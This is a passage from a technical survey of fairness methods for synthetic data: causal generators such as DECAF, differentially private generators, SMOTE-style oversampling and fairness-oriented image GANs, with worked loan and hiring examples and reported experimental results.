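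One discriminator compares the first copy's records with real ones. The other sees only the second copy's outcomes and guesses which sex the program set. If it can do no better than chance, sex has no effect on the outcome in the synthetic data. Other versions pass the change in sex only along chosen paths, such as those through marital status, or compare only people of a particular race and country of birth.

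On the Adult income data, with every column reduced to two values, CFGAN cut the total effect of sex on income from 0.194 to 0.010. FairGAN cut it to 0.002, but its records were almost three times as far from the real ones as CFGAN's on a chi-squared measure. CFGAN's records were about as close to the real ones as those of a causal GAN with no fairness mechanism.

CFGAN's users have to choose a definition of fairness before training, and a different definition requires a new model. Van Breugel and colleagues add that the design does not easily extend to several protected attributes. Xu, Wu and colleagues measured the effect of sex in the synthetic data, but they tested classifiers trained on those data only for accuracy and left out the most important test, whether the classifiers' predictions were fair.

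### DECAF's substitute values

DECAF, the 2021 generator of van Breugel and colleagues, takes fairness out of training altogether. Each column Xᵢ again has its own sub-network, Gᵢ:

Xᵢ = Gᵢ(the columns with arrows into Xᵢ, Zᵢ),

where Zᵢ is a random number. A single discriminator judges the complete record, as in an ordinary GAN. The trained generator therefore imitates the biased data, bias included.

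The program cuts arrows in the causal graph when it generates records. To cut the arrow from postcode to loan, for example, it gives the loan sub-network a substitute postcode but keeps the person's own postcode in the record. The model's weights do not change, so one trained model can produce a separate dataset for each definition of fairness.

The publisher can draw each substitute at random from the whole column or use one fixed value. Suppose the program cuts the arrow from race to loan in the loan example. With random substitutes, it treats half of all applicants as black, and the approval rates become 63% for white and 43% for black applicants. If it treats everyone as white, the rates are 68% and 48%. The gap is 20 percentage points either way, but treating everyone as white removes the old penalty, while random substitutes apply it to half the applicants regardless of their race.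 Van Breugel and colleagues compared the two choices in their credit experiment, where they knew which group the added bias had harmed. Both choices removed the bias, but the fixed value gave better data. Their main experiments use random substitutes.

### Which arrows each definition removes

For fairness through unawareness, the program cuts the arrow from S to Y. If S and Y both influence a third column, the program must also cut the arrow from one of them to that column. For example, an interest rate might depend on both the applicant's race (S) and the bank's decision (Y). A classifier given the rate could then predict the decision better if it were also given the applicant's race.

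For demographic parity, the program cuts every arrow between Y and a column that depends on S in the real data. Postcode and qualifications both depend on race, so it also cuts the arrows between them and Y.

Conditional fairness lies between unawareness and demographic parity. The publisher names admissible attributes, through which a group difference is legitimate, and the program keeps their arrows to the outcome. It cuts the arrow from any other column that still depends on S among people with the same admissible attributes. If qualifications are admissible, for example, it cuts the arrow from postcode, because equally qualified black and white applicants still tend to live in different places. The result is unawareness if every feature is admissible and demographic parity if none is.

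With random substitutes, the loan example works out as follows:

| Definition | Arrows into "loan" that the program cuts | White approved | Black approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 68% | 38% | 0.30 |
| Unawareness | Race | 63% | 43% | 0.20 |
| Conditional fairness | Race, postcode | 57% | 49% | 0.08 |
| Demographic parity | Race, postcode, qualifications | 53% | 53% | 0 |

In the last row, each loan outcome is random, with the same probabilities for every applicant, so a classifier can learn nothing from the data. Most real datasets have a few features unrelated to S, and the arrows for these features remain in the graph.

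The gap of 0.08 under conditional fairness is in the synthetic loans, and a classifier trained on them can have a larger gap. After those cuts, well-qualified applicants have a 73% chance of a loan and the others have a 33% chance. A classifier that accepts everyone with a better than even chance would accept only the well-qualified applicants, who make up 60% of real white applicants and 40% of real black applicants. Its gap would be 0.20, but it would still satisfy conditional fairness because equally qualified people get the same decision.

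An arrow in the causal graph is either present or absent, so the method cannot aim for a small gap of the kind the 80% rule permits. It also cannot enforce equal opportunity, which depends on the later classifier's errors.

### DECAF on the Adult data

For the Adult data, with sex as S, van Breugel and colleagues used a graph that an algorithm had discovered in earlier research. They treated education, occupation, type of employer and working hours as admissible. For conditional fairness, they removed the arrows into income from sex, marital status and relationship (the column that distinguishes husbands from wives). For demographic parity, they also removed the arrows into income from the four admissible columns.

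DECAF was tested in the same way as FairGAN, with ten runs of each version and 2,000 held-out real records. The last column gives the change in predictions when only a person's recorded sex was switched.

| Training data | AUC | Parity gap | Change when sex is switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.807 | 0.180 | 0.116 |
| FairGAN | 0.766 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.781 | 0.198 | 0.152 |
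| DECAF, unawareness | 0.765 | 0.054 | 0.004 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.769 | 0.039 | 0.003 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Under conditional fairness, DECAF's gap was less than half of FairGAN's, at about the same AUC. Demographic parity nearly eliminated the gap but lowered AUC by another 0.097, because income could then depend only on the remaining columns, such as race.

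When van Breugel and colleagues simply deleted the sex column before training DECAF and cut no arrows, the results were almost as good, with an AUC of 0.769 and a gap of 0.044. They argue that deletion is a poor method in principle because, if race influences both postcode and loans, hiding race strengthens the apparent link between postcode and loans, and a generator will reproduce that link. The Adult figures show little sign of this, so they are weak evidence for cutting arrows instead of deleting a column.

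### Wrong graphs and hidden causes

Nobody knows the true causal graph of the Adult data or of most other tables. For the three definitions above, the graph only has to show correctly which columns depend on which. If someone mistakenly drew the arrow from postcode to race instead of from race to postcode, the two would still depend on each other, and the program would still cut the arrow from postcode to loan. Other definitions forbid only influences that run along the arrows from S to Y, so under those the same mistake would leave redlining in place.

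A missing arrow is more dangerous. If the graph omits the connection between race and postcode, even the demographic parity rule leaves the arrow from postcode to loan in place, and a classifier trained on the data will redline.

Van Breugel and colleagues tested wrong graphs on their credit data by randomly removing, adding or reversing arrows, with ten runs for each change. Removing arrows made the records less realistic, while adding or reversing them did little harm. The cuts made to remove bias still reduced it. But the test was mild, because the bias they had added ran along one direct arrow and they did not allow new arrows from ethnicity to anything that influenced approval.

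Unrecorded causes are another problem. Suppose family wealth depends on race and helps people repay loans, but the bank has no column for it. Its influence then looks like a direct arrow from race to loan. All three definitions cut that arrow, and nobody can declare wealth admissible because it has no column. Van Breugel and colleagues imitated a hidden cause by deleting education level from both the credit data and the graph, and DECAF still had small gaps and a high AUC. They concede that definitions based on what would have happened to the same person in another group require a correction for hidden causes, which is generally impossible. Xu, Wu and colleagues assume that the recorded columns are enough to calculate every effect they need.

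Even a correct causal graph does not determine which attributes are admissible. The path from race to a loan decision through qualifications has the same structure as the path through postcode, so people have to judge whether each attribute is admissible.

### Cutting before a private generator is fitted

Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala (2022), in *PreFair*, cut the graph before fitting the generator. They start from MST, a generator with differential privacy, which formally limits how much one person's record can change what is released. A budget, epsilon, sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon means more privacy and more random noise.

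MST works in four steps:

1. It counts the values in each column and adds noise to the counts.
2. It selects pairs of columns with strong associations until they link all the columns in a tree, which has exactly one path between any two columns.
3. It counts the combinations of values in each selected pair, again with noise.
4. It fits a model to these counts and draws synthetic records from it.

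The links have no direction, so the tree is not a causal graph, but PreFair still uses it to enforce conditional fairness. Before the second step, it excludes every pair that links an outcome to a column that is neither admissible nor an outcome. On the Adult data, MST linked sex directly to income. PreFair linked sex to education and education to income, so sex can be related to income in the synthetic data only through education. This holds regardless of the order in which the program draws the columns.

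Ruling out pairs in advance can exclude the best tree. Pujol and colleagues prove that finding the fair tree with the strongest total association is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their exhaustive search found a better tree in a worked example but usually gave worse data, because it has to divide the privacy budget among all possible pairs, which adds more noise. With epsilon at 10, its error on pairs of columns was as much as 60% higher than MST's.

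With epsilon at 1, training a neural network on PreFair's data instead of MST's reduced the parity gap by 36% on Adult, 34% on COMPAS and 37% on a larger census file. Accuracy barely changed on Adult and the census file but fell by about 14% on COMPAS. The size of the improvement on COMPAS is unclear, because the paper elsewhere gives median gaps of 0.25 for MST and 0.075 for PreFair with the same settings, a 70% reduction. The networks were also tested on the same records used to fit the generators.

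In *Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis*, Ghahramanpour and Milani (2026) relax PreFair's rule. Their method, PrivCI, checks each pair of attributes as the tree grows and rejects it only if it would complete a path between S and the outcome that avoids the admissible attributes. The AUC of a logistic regression was 0.04 to 0.10 higher than with PreFair on four datasets and the same on Adult. The synthetic data satisfied the fairness condition equally well.

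The relaxed rule gives up a useful protection, PreFair's exclusion of the link between loans and postcodes. PrivCI can keep that link as long as it does not also link postcodes to race, which is the misplaced cut from the loan example. In the experiments, PrivCI did not make classifiers clearly less fair than PreFair did. The equalised odds gap fell significantly on two datasets and did not change significantly on the other three. Ghahramanpour and Milani did not report parity gaps, and they acknowledge that independence in the data does not guarantee every kind of fairness in a classifier.

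### The same cuts in ten generators

Cutting arrows does not require a GAN. Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *TabSCM*, build a causal generator that uses diffusion for numerical columns and decision trees for categories. It runs up to 583 times faster than generators based on diffusion alone, and its separate rule for each column gives a publisher something to inspect and change. But whether DECAF's cuts would work in other generators remained untested until September 2026, when Golob and colleagues added all three definitions to ten generators from four families:

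- **Count-based generators:** MST and two others that fit a model to noisy counts. They choose their own links between columns.
- **Causal GANs:** DECAF and three variants, two of them private.
- **Causal diffusion:** one ordinary and one private version, with a small diffusion model for each column.
- **Causal TabPFN:** a tabular foundation model that predicts each column from the real records.

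Golob and colleagues drew the graphs for the last three families by hand. The six private generators each had three settings, one per privacy budget, and the other four had one each, which makes 22 settings. Each setting ran on two datasets with four options (no cut or one of the three definitions), three choices of protected and admissible attributes, and five random seeds, for a total of 22 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 2,640 runs.

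The table gives the parity gap and the AUC on held-out data from real people. For runs with several protected attributes, it gives the largest gap. Results for private generators are at epsilon = 10. The averages exclude runs in which a classifier had learned little even without a cut.

| Dataset and family | No cut | Unawareness | Conditional fairness | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
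| Adult, count-based | 0.210 / 0.794 | 0.192 / 0.795 | 0.125 / 0.737 | 0.103 / 0.640 |
| Adult, causal GAN | 0.164 / 0.770 | 0.144 / 0.762 | 0.036 / 0.612 | 0.018 / 0.535 |
| Adult, causal diffusion | 0.159 / 0.805 | 0.159 / 0.805 | 0.039 / 0.622 | 0.025 / 0.493 |
| Adult, TabPFN | 0.200 / 0.846 | 0.200 / 0.842 | 0.081 / 0.655 | 0.056 / 0.489 |
| COMPAS, count-based | 0.234 / 0.662 | 0.192 / 0.666 | 0.178 / 0.644 | 0.168 / 0.626 |
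| COMPAS, causal GAN | 0.254 / 0.653 | 0.216 / 0.649 | 0.219 / 0.620 | 0.160 / 0.554 |
| COMPAS, causal diffusion | 0.218 / 0.647 | 0.156 / 0.633 | 0.159 / 0.601 | 0.137 / 0.515 |
| COMPAS, TabPFN | 0.338 / 0.693 | 0.226 / 0.676 | 0.225 / 0.633 | 0.104 / 0.536 |

Conditional fairness and demographic parity reduced the average gap in every family on both datasets, so the method carries over. But conditional fairness lowered AUC by about 0.08 on average and demographic parity by about 0.16, with much larger losses on Adult than on COMPAS. On Adult, demographic parity left three of the four families with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.54, close to chance. A test with scrambled labels suggests that lost accuracy explains most of the reduction in the gap for TabPFN and diffusion.

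This damage barely changes the usual measure of realism, which compares pairs of columns in the synthetic and real data on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Golob and colleagues found that the cuts changed this distance by only 0.001 to 0.003 on average. Most pairs do not include the outcome, so a table can look just as realistic by this measure after its outcome column has become nearly random.

The count-based generators still had the largest gap on Adult, 0.103, after the demographic parity rule broke every path between S and the outcome. They check for complete paths, as PrivCI does, so they may have kept a link between income and a proxy while dropping the link between that proxy and S. This would also help explain why they kept more of their AUC.

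### Why a later cut costs more

Golob and colleagues also divided the effects of conditional fairness by the number of arrows or links it removed. On average, each removal reduced the parity gap by about 0.03 in both the count-based generators and the causal GANs and diffusion models. But it lowered AUC by 0.014 in the count-based generators and by 0.033 in the others.

They attribute the difference to timing. A count-based generator never measures the excluded pair and fits its model to everything else. DECAF trains its sub-networks before it cuts an edge, so the substituted values can form combinations that were absent from a sub-network's training data. On the Adult data, drawing sex and relationship at random can produce a male wife, and the income sub-network then has little basis for its prediction.

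Part of the difference would remain even if every sub-network predicted perfectly. In the loan example, conditional fairness with substitute values gives well-qualified applicants a 73% chance of a loan and the others 33%. A generator fitted without the links from race and postcode would learn the actual approval rates for each level of qualification, which are about 75% and 31%. Those rates predict real loans slightly better, but with them qualifications act as a partial proxy for race and postcode, so the gap in the synthetic loans would be 0.089 instead of 0.080.

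The experiment does not isolate the effect of timing, because the two kinds of generator also differ in their graphs and in how they model the data. A direct test would cut the same edges in the same generator, once before training and once after.

### Two results for unawareness

The 2026 results differ most from those in the DECAF paper for the mildest cut, unawareness. In the 2021 experiment, removing the single arrow from sex to income reduced the parity gap on Adult from 0.198 to 0.054. In the 2026 experiment, unawareness reduced the gap by between 0.001 and 0.020, depending on the family, and none of these reductions was clearly different from zero. The reductions on COMPAS were larger, between 0.039 and 0.111.

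Chance cannot explain the 2021 result, since the standard deviations over its ten runs were 0.013 or less. The graphs probably explain some of the difference. The hand-drawn graphs for Adult averaged only 0.75 direct arrows from a protected attribute to income, so some runs had no such arrow to cut. Golob and colleagues also describe 15 pairs of runs on Adult in which the private count-based generators had not linked S to income in the first place.

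Other evidence supports the smaller effect. Xu, Wu and colleagues found no direct discrimination in the Adult data, but they found an effect of 0.175 along the paths through marital status alone. In 2012, Kamiran and Calders deleted the sex column and saw almost no change in a decision tree's gap.

DECAF may have assigned more influence to the direct arrow from sex than the data required. With no arrows cut, switching a person's sex changed the predictions by 0.152 for a classifier trained on DECAF's records and by 0.116 for one trained on the original records. For married people, the relationship column reveals sex, so a generator can reproduce the same incomes by relying on either column. Cutting the arrow from sex removes only the influence that training placed on it, so two equally realistic generators could respond very differently to the same cut.

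## Adding synthetic records for under-represented groups

An organisation can keep all its real records and use a generator to add synthetic ones where a combination of group and outcome is rare, such as women the firm hired. Unlike FairGAN, this approach does not try to hide S. The extra records give a classifier more examples of suitable women, which should narrow the equal opportunity gap.

### Interpolating between neighbours

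The standard method, SMOTE, is older than the research on fair data. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2011, first published in 2002) designed it to help classifiers recognise rare outcomes, such as signs of cancer in a mammogram. SMOTE takes a record with the rare outcome, finds its five nearest neighbours with the same outcome, and picks one of them. It then creates a new record at a random point on the line between the two. For example, if one hired woman has four years' experience and a test score of 60, and the neighbour has eight years and a score of 80, a new record a quarter of the way along has five years and a score of 65. For fairness, researchers run SMOTE separately within each combination of S and Y.

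Copying the rare records is simpler, but a decision tree then tends to draw small regions around the copied points. SMOTE's interpolated records fill the space between those points, so the tree learns broader regions. On mammography data with 260 rare cases and 10,923 common ones, trees trained with SMOTE were smaller than those trained with heavy copying and recognised the rare cases better.

Interpolation doesn't work for categories, because there is no value between "nurse" and "engineer". A variant for mixed data, SMOTE-NC, interpolates the numbers and gives the new record the most common category among the neighbours, so unusual occupations seldom appear in the synthetic records. On the Adult data, SMOTE-NC gave a lower AUC than discarding some of the records with the common outcome. Applying SMOTE to the numerical columns alone did not beat discarding records either. Chawla and colleagues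 suspect that these columns vary so much among people with the rare outcome that many interpolated records landed among people with the common one.

SMOTE-NC also fails on a table with only categorical columns, because it uses the spread of the numerical columns to set the distance between two categories. *SMOTE-ENC* (2021) avoids this by converting each category into a number that reflects its association with the rare outcome.

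### How imbalance moves the decision boundary

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, give a theory of when such additions help. Their classifier uses only the features and accepts anyone whose estimated chance of the positive outcome is at least one half. This is the same as accepting anyone whose estimated odds, the chance of a positive outcome divided by the chance of a negative one, are at least 1.

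Unequal base rates can open a gap. In the hiring file, men's odds are 50/50 = 1 and women's are 20/80 = 0.25, so the ratio of the two, OR, is 4. Giving women the men's odds would take four times as many hired women, 80 instead of 20. Among applicants with the same features x, let ω be the women's share of those the firm hired. The women's part of these hires grows by a factor of OR and the men's part stays the same, which multiplies the odds at x by (1 − ω) + OR × ω. On a logarithmic scale, the odds therefore rise by

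log(1 + (OR − 1)ω).

If ω is 0, the odds don't change and the cut-off stays at 50%. If ω is 1, the odds quadruple, and the classifier accepts anyone whose chance of being hired in the original file was at least 20%. If ω is 20/70, women's overall share of the hires, the cut-off falls to 35%.

Men with the same features benefit too, so the gap narrows only if the people who cross the boundary include a larger share of the suitable women than of the suitable men. Suppose 12 of the 70 hires lie just below the boundary, six women and six men. Accepting them raises the women's rate by 6/20 = 0.30 and the men's by 6/50 = 0.12, which narrows the gap by 0.18. Ma and colleagues generalise this calculation into a lower bound on the gap in the original classifier:

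gap ≥ [κc / (mw)] × log(1 + (OR − 1)(w + κ)).

Here m and w are the men's and women's shares of all positive records. Just below the boundary, women's share of positive records exceeds w by at least κ, and c is the minimum density of positive records there.

Unequal group sizes can open a gap even if both groups have the same base rate. Suppose a test underrates women, so that at a given score 60% of women are suitable but only 40% of men. With equal numbers of men and women, half the people with that score are suitable, and the classifier accepts them. With nine men for every woman, the suitable share falls to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the classifier rejects them all, which harms suitable women more than suitable men. Under similar conditions at the boundary, the gap grows at least in proportion to how far the larger group's share exceeds one half. If the test overrated women instead,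 adding records of women would move the boundary in the wrong direction.

### Balancing the hiring file

Full balancing adds synthetic records to each combination of group and outcome until all four are as large as the largest.

| Records | Real | Synthetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Rejected men | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Hired women | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Rejected women | 80 | 0 | 80 |

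If the records of 60 suitable women never reached the file, adding 60 synthetic records of hired women restores the right number. This can also work where reweighing failed, in the case where managers rejected suitable women at random and hired only 13 of the 50 with strong applications. If the synthetic hired women resemble the real ones, hires among women with strong applications rise from 13 to about 53 and outnumber the 37 rejections, so the model accepts all 50 of these women. Among the other 50 women, hires rise from about 7 to 27 but remain fewer than the 43 rejections. The model therefore accepts the strong applicants of both sexes, and its parity gap falls from 0.50 to zero. Reweighing kept the overall hiring rate at 35%, whereas full balancing raises it to 50%.

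But if the firm had judged every applicant correctly, 37 of the 50 women the balanced model accepts would be unsuitable. Ma and colleagues therefore distinguish imbalance caused by sampling, which adding the right records can correct, from real differences in the population. When the differences are real, balancing deliberately trains the model on data that do not match the actual population.

Their theorem that full balancing narrows the equal opportunity gap has several conditions:

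- The disadvantaged group has the lower base rate, and neither group's rate exceeds one half.
- The disadvantaged group is over-represented among positive people just below the boundary.
- Balancing does not reverse the direction of the gap.
- The advantaged group is still the majority after the first step, which equalises the base rates.

The hiring file does not meet the last condition, because adding 60 hired women brings it to 160 women and 100 men. For the theorem to apply, the file would need more than 160 male applicants. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing can still help, as it did in the example above.

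Even perfect balancing may leave a gap between groups, because it equalises the number of records but not their features. If suitable women tend to have features that the classifier scores lower, the classifier will still reject them more often than suitable men.

### Generator error and the need for real people

The theory measures a generator's error in each of the four combinations by the total variation distance between its records and real ones. The overall error weights each combination by the synthetic records it contributes. For the hiring file it is

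(30 × error for hired men + 30 × error for rejected men + 60 × error for hired women) / 320.

Hired women have the largest weight, but the generator is trained on only 20 real examples of them. With errors of 0.1 for the men and 0.2 for the women, the total error is 0.056. The guaranteed improvement is reduced by a constant times the square root of the total error, so cutting that error to a quarter only halves the reduction.

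With unlimited data and a perfect generator, adding synthetic records for a group has the same effect as giving that group's real records larger weights. In practice, a generator may do better than reweighting by filling gaps between sparse records or by using information from other datasets.

As the number n of real records grows and the generator improves, the trained classifier's gap approaches that of an ideal balanced classifier. The difference shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. Ma and colleagues also prove that no procedure can guarantee a faster rate than 1/√n across all the distributions they consider, so halving the difference takes about four times as many real records. Synthetic records don't count towards n, because records generated from the same sample contain no independent information about the population.

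### Choosing where to add

Since equal numbers need not give the smallest gap, Ma and colleagues propose a search, ACASA, that decides how many records to add to each combination:

1. The program starts with no synthetic records and considers adding a fixed number to one combination, or removing synthetic records it added earlier.
2. For each option, it trains the generator and classifier on part of the real data, then measures the equal opportunity gap and the error rate on the rest.
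3. It discards options that raise the error rate by more than a set amount compared with using no synthetic records.
4. It takes the remaining option with the smallest gap, if the improvement is large enough. Otherwise it tries nearby combinations of changes, and stops if none helps.

They prove that the search finds an allocation close to the best one permitted, but the proof assumes that the gap depends on the allocation in a well-behaved way. One version of this assumption cannot hold with a perfect generator, because enlarging all four combinations in proportion would leave the classifier unchanged. A second result replaces it with a different condition.

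In their main simulation, one group had 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative records, and the other had 1,000 positive and 3,000 negative. The table gives averages over 200 runs of a logistic regression.

| Training data | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.280 | 0.619 | 0.771 |
| Full balancing with weights | 0.236 | 0.735 | 0.792 |
| Full balancing with SMOTE | 0.214 | 0.756 | 0.813 |
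| ACASA with weights | 0.167 | 0.731 | 0.806 |
| ACASA with SMOTE | 0.145 | 0.753 | 0.821 |

Choosing the allocation mattered more than generating records. With weights alone, the search cut the gap by a further 0.069, whereas replacing weights with SMOTE in full balancing cut it by 0.022. About half of the original gap remained even in the best case. Accuracy rose partly because the test data had equal numbers in all four combinations, while the original training data had twice as many negative records as positive ones. Lowering the original classifier's cut-off might have achieved much of the same gain. AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off, rose less.

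In other simulations, they reduced one group's positive records from 1,500 to 30, or the whole group from 3,000 to 60. Balancing narrowed the gap over most of the range but became unstable near the extremes. The theory also does not cover SMOTE's good results. SMOTE's synthetic records fall on a limited number of lines between real records, so their total variation distance from a continuous distribution can be large even when they look realistic.

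On the COMPAS data, with sex as S, full balancing narrowed the gap, averaged over 100 random splits, and ACASA narrowed it further. SMOTE did better than weights, and a diffusion model did about as well as SMOTE when the search limited the loss of accuracy. But the positive outcome here is reoffending. If the original classifier misses a larger share of reoffending women than of reoffending men, closing the gap means flagging more women as likely to reoffend, and it is doubtful that this benefits them.

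### Tests on health data

*Bias Mitigation via Synthetic Data Generation* (Hameed, Qureshi and Kaushik, 2024) reviews medical research and finds that synthetic data can improve both accuracy and fairness, depending on the generator and the original data. BayesBoost, a method designed for this purpose, looks for people who are under-represented or whose outcomes a model predicts badly. It then generates similar records with a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities of each column's values depend on the columns that point to it.

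Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, compared BayesBoost, which three of the five authors had helped develop, with four neural generators. Their source data were 10,000 records for predicting heart attacks, which were already synthetic, and 1,879 records for predicting diabetes. The sensitive attribute S was ethnicity, and Asian patients were the protected group. The researchers made 150 synthetic datasets with each generator and trained classifiers only on synthetic records, so the experiment does not test the effect of adding BayesBoost's records to real ones.

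A random forest trained on BayesBoost's diabetes data had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.951 when trained on the original data, 0.900 on data from a variational autoencoder and 0.500 on data from CTGAN. Alattal and colleagues left the neural generators at their default settings, which may have put those models at a disadvantage. They also ran DECAF without removing any arrows from its causal graph, reasoning that ethnicity can matter for diagnosis.

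BayesBoost nearly doubled the share of some minorities, while DECAF and the autoencoder left some small ethnic groups out entirely. But BayesBoost did not achieve equalised odds. On the heart data, where a ratio of 1 means that a group's error rates match those of Asian patients, its ratios were 1.50 to 1.71 for Black patients and 0.46 to 0.60 for the group labelled "other". The autoencoder stayed closest to the original data on this measure. BayesBoost did best on predictive parity, which compares the share of positive predictions that are correct across groups, so the paper's claim that BayesBoost is consistently fairer holds for only some of its measures.

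### Synthetic diversity and consent

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, object that synthetic records can make a dataset look diverse without including more people. They call this diversity-washing. One of them created synthetic faces to test facial recognition. When set to generate random races, the software produced equal numbers of men and women but mostly white faces, because it had no variations for several groups, including Black women. They also criticise a Microsoft dataset of 100,000 synthetic faces built from 511 scans, only 30 of which were of Black men. The hiring file has the same weakness on a small scale, since its 80 hired women would still be based on 20 real ones.

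Whitney and Norman are also concerned about consent. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models trained on data they collected deceptively. These cases have usually depended on a lack of consent. A company that trains on synthetic records can obscure whose data it started from, which makes such cases harder to bring and deletion harder to verify. Whitney and Norman argue that this shifts power from the people in the data to the designers, who decide what members of a missing group are like.

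Collecting more real data is not always better, however. Whitney and Norman themselves warn that it can expose marginalised people to more surveillance. They defend their own synthetic faces as necessary for checking facial recognition claims in criminal justice. They also suggest that communities could create synthetic data about themselves, giving them control over how the data represents them.

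For tables, the best reply to the charge of diversity-washing is to treat synthetic records as a way of weighting real ones and not claim that they add diversity. An organisation can publish the number of real people in each combination of group and outcome, and measure fairness only on real people, as ACASA does. The objection about consent remains, because the 60 synthetic women still derive from the applications of 20 real ones. The organisation would need permission to use those applications, and a record of which data went into the generator that a regulator could check.

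## Image generators with balanced output

Fair image generation can mean two things. A developer who trains a classifier on synthetic photographs wants each person's recorded outcome not to depend on the protected attribute S, which is also what FairGAN was designed to achieve for tabular data. Someone who asks a model for pictures of doctors isn't predicting an outcome, but may want a certain share of the doctors to be women.

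### Synthetic faces with fairer outcomes

Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness GAN*, pursued the first aim. Their generator receives S and a list of random numbers, and produces an image X with an outcome Y. A discriminator judges whether the image and outcome look real together and whether the image looks real by itself. It also guesses S twice, once from the image and once from the outcome. The generator's loss is

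L_G = L(pair) + L(image) − L(S | X) + L(S | Y),

where each L is the average log probability that the discriminator gives to the right answer for synthetic records. Lowering the loss makes the fakes harder to spot and S harder to guess from the outcome. Because of the minus sign, it also makes S easier to guess from the image. FairGAN's second discriminator, by contrast, discourages features that reveal S.

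A second version, for equal opportunity, counts the last term only when Y = 1. But equal opportunity compares predictions with true outcomes, and each of these records has only one outcome. If a positive outcome is independent of S, both groups have the same positive rate, so the condition is again demographic parity.

The main experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The protected attribute S was sex, and the outcome Y was whether paid labellers had called the person attractive. Sattigeri and colleagues trained classifiers on real or synthetic faces and tested them on held-out real ones.

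| Training data | Attractive women rejected | Attractive men rejected | Parity gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 12.1% | 42.2% | 0.50 | 20.2% |
| Fairness GAN, demographic parity | 18.2% | 40.7% | 0.39 | 29.1% |
| Fairness GAN, equal opportunity | 21.2% | 43.7% | 0.40 | 26.6% |

We calculated the parity gaps from the published error rates. Sattigeri and colleagues instead report the difference between the groups' error rates as demographic parity, and this difference fell from 0.045 to 0.026. The classifier in the second row is still far from parity, because it accepts 71% of women and 32% of men. The equal opportunity gap fell from 0.30 to 0.23 in both versions, mostly because the classifiers rejected more of the attractive women.

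In the parity version, the generated men also had fuller lips, less defined jaws and bigger eyes. In a test with skin tone as S, the equal opportunity version made the average attractive face in the dark-skinned group slightly lighter than its counterpart in the light-skinned group. Sattigeri and colleagues consider it an advantage that people can inspect the data this way, but inspection also reveals a serious fault in the generator, which made the groups more alike partly by erasing what distinguished them.

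### Pairs of faces

*Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) leaves the GAN biased and corrects the set of images drawn from it. If people with glasses usually wear hats in the training photographs, for example, a hat classifier may rely on glasses. The method therefore generates each face twice, with and without glasses, without changing whether the person wears a hat.

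The GAN turns a list of random numbers, z, into a face. Ramaswamy and colleagues label 10,000 such faces automatically and fit two linear classifiers to the lists, one for the target label (hat) and one for S (glasses). Let w_t and w_g be the directions, each of length 1, in which the two scores rise fastest, and b_g the constant in the score for S. The partner of z is

z′ = z − 2 × (w_g·z + b_g) / (1 − (w_g·w_t)²) × (w_g − (w_g·w_t) w_t).

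The last bracket is the direction for S minus its component along the target direction. Moving along it reverses the score for S without changing the target score. Both faces receive the label that a classifier gives to the first.

They added 160,000 pairs to 162,770 real CelebA photographs and trained a classifier for each of many labels, with perceived gender as S. The table averages 20 labels, leaving out those the original labellers applied inconsistently. The first row is calculated from the published averages. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks positive images above negative ones.

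| Training data | Equal opportunity gap, in points | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 19.4 | 82.3 |
| Real photographs and pairs | 16.7 | 81.5 |
| Real photographs with weights | 5.7 | 79.6 |

The gain from pairs is smaller than the margin of error, which is nearly five points. Simple weighting narrowed the gap far more, though it lost more precision and skewed the classifier's errors in the opposite direction. The pairing did matter. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added ordinary GAN images without partners, the classifiers became less fair than with real photographs alone.

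Paired images cannot correct a biased label. In CelebA, some men labelled "young" look older than women labelled "not young", so the label means something different for each sex. Fitting separate target directions for men and women reduced the gap for six such labels from 21.4 to 17.2 points on validation data.

### GANs that favour one group

Balanced training images may not be enough to make a generator's output balanced. Kenfack, Arapov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, trained a GAN ten times on handwritten digits, half of them white on black and half black on white. In most runs one colour dominated the output, though not always the same one. When the training data were split 70 to 30, the generators mostly produced the larger group.

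Kenfack and colleagues also examined a GAN trained on CelebA, where 61.4% of the faces are women's. It produced mostly light-skinned women. It produced few black faces, and most of those were of lower quality. The researchers propose choosing the group first and then generating an image to match, as FairGAN does with records. Their other proposal is to train several generators in turn and penalise each for imitating the earlier ones.

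Image generators are not always more biased than their training data. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, found that two face GANs were less biased than their training photographs. Unlike faces, digits in opposite colours have no intermediate forms, which may make it easier for training to settle on one group.

### Weights from a small reference set

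Photographs from the internet seldom come with a record of S, which reweighing needs to calculate its weights. In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) estimate the weights using a second, smaller collection assembled to be representative, and neither collection needs labels for S.

They train a classifier to tell which collection an image comes from. If c(x) is its estimated probability that image x comes from the reference set, the weight of an image in the large set is

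w(x) = P_ref(x) / P_bias(x) = γ × c(x) / (1 − c(x)),

where γ corrects for the sizes of the two sets. Suppose 90% of the large set and 50% of the reference set are women, and the sets differ in no other way. A woman in the large set then gets a weight of 0.50/0.90 = 0.56, and a man gets 0.50/0.10 = 5. Of every 100 people in the large set, the 90 women and the ten men now count as 50 each. A GAN trains on both sets together with these weights, and reference images keep a weight of 1.

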